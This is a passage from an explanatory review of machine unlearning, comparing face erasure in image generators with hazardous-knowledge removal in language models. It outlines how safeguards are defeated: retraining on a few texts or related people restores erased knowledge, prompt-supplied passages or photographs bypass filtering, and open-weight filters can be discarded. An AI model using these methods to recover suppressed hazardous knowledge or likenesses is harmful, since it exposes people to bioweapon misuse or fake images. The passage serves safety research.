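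Lee and colleagues did not test image generators, and none of the erasure studies discussed earlier trained a fresh generator in this way. A student learns whatever its teacher still produces. If an erased generator returns a politician's face when a prompt describes his office, as three models did in Fuchi and Takagi's test, the student could learn the face too. The developer would have to make the erasure work for descriptions before starting the distillation. The student would also have to start from random or heavily damaged weights, because a copy of the teacher would inherit the knowledge that the erasure had hidden.

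### Removing information and suppressing outputs

Even complete removal might not give people what they want. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that "unlearning" covers two aims. Removal means that particular training data no longer influence the model. Suppression means that the model, or the service built around it, no longer shows certain outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

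Someone who never agreed to the use of their photographs may mainly want what the model learned from them removed. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, though lawyers still disagree about how this applies to trained models. An output check would not meet a request for removal, because it leaves the photographs' influence in the weights.

Someone who objects to fake pictures of themselves mainly wants to suppress the model's output, and deleting their photographs from the training data may not be enough to do that. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model can produce a particular phone number from its general knowledge of phone numbers, even if that number was never in the training data. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which could still draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data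 contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings of him.

The CommonCanvas example is good evidence that thoroughly deleting something from training data is hard. The data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and Mickey was in some of them. The generator was therefore trained on images of the character, though not the ones a copyright owner would have asked to remove. This makes the example only weak evidence that a generator can draw something absent from its training data.

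For a real face, the second possibility is very unlikely if the user only types text, because there are far more possible faces than phone numbers and a description rarely specifies all the details that make someone recognisable. It becomes likely when the user supplies a photograph. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about language models, which can use a removed fact if the user includes it in the prompt.

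The first difficulty, deciding what to delete, applies to everyone. Photographs of a person may include portraits, family pictures, and street scenes with the person in the background. Deleting only the portraits could leave enough for the model to produce a likeness, but deleting everything also removes pictures of other people.

### Is a face like a fact?

A face is in some ways easier to remove than technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but less well for general tendencies, such as using abusive language. One person's face fits the first description, because nobody can work it out from other people's faces. But people can often work out dangerous knowledge from other information. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a school chemistry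 course.

Results for unsafe pictures fit this distinction. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on sets of pictures with different shares of unsafe material. When they removed every picture flagged by any of four automatic judges, 13.6 percent of the generated images were still unsafe. A generator can assemble a violent scene from harmless parts, but it can't assemble a particular stranger's face without information about what that face looks like.

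Faces are also easier to score than a language model's knowledge, despite the weaknesses of face recognisers. Multiple-choice questions can reward a model for spotting patterns in the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A language model might also fail such a test and still help with a practical task, or pass it and be of little use. A test of an image generator can directly score the pictures that the restriction is meant to prevent.

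These features would make Deeb and Roger's test well suited to image generators. Researchers could erase a hundred people from a model, retrain it on new photographs of eighty of them, and see whether it can again depict the other twenty, even though the retraining included no pictures of them. Suriyakumar and colleagues ran a similar test, but they retrained on celebrities they had not erased. Retraining on people from the erased group might be a stronger attack because it would directly reverse whatever the erasure had done to the group as a whole.

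The comparison is weakest on how much successful removal achieves. With a system such as *FaceSnap* (2026), a single photograph is enough to put a face into a generator, and someone who wants a fake picture of a senator can find a photograph in seconds. Technical knowledge can be much harder to replace. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that gathering good training material could become a serious obstacle for an attacker. Removing knowledge from the weights may therefore delay someone who wants to misuse biology.

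Even technical knowledge is sometimes easy to supply. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. But a user who has that passage already has the answer, so the model adds less than if it had supplied the answer itself. When a user supplies a photograph of a face, by contrast, the generator still does the harmful part, which is placing the person in an invented scene.

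Image generators also seem to need few examples to learn a new artistic style. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a generator trained only on photographs, with no paintings. After brief training on a few works by one artist, it imitated the style about as well as generators trained on huge numbers of artworks. Leaving something out of training gives little lasting protection when a few examples can teach it.

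### The case for unlearning as one layer

Not all defenders of unlearning claim that it removes everything. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, although they think this is difficult to verify. Bogen and colleagues, who sharply criticize exaggerated claims about unlearning, still consider it one useful tool among several. They expect that courts and regulators may sometimes ask for reasonable efforts rather than perfect results.

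The argument is strongest for a hosted service, because most of the attacks that recovered knowledge in 2024 required access to the weights or activations, which ordinary users don't have. An unlearned model can also fail on different requests than another safeguard does. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations when it processes unwanted text. Filtering protected better against retraining, while circuit breaking stopped the model from using passages supplied in the prompt. The combination also resisted some other attacks better than either method alone.

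Combining two safeguards adds little if one attack defeats both. Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hidden knowledge with the same ten texts whether the model had undergone unlearning or refusal training, so using both might not have stopped that attack. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models and also supplied the relevant passage, no combination of safeguards withstood the attack.

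Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can discard any filter around them, so open models can use the fewest layers of protection even though they most need several. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems in making such models safe and notes that research on safety tools for them is limited. Filtering the training data has the best evidence so far of surviving deliberate retraining in these models. However, that evidence comes from text models, and a user with a photograph of someone can get round the filtering to generate that person's face.
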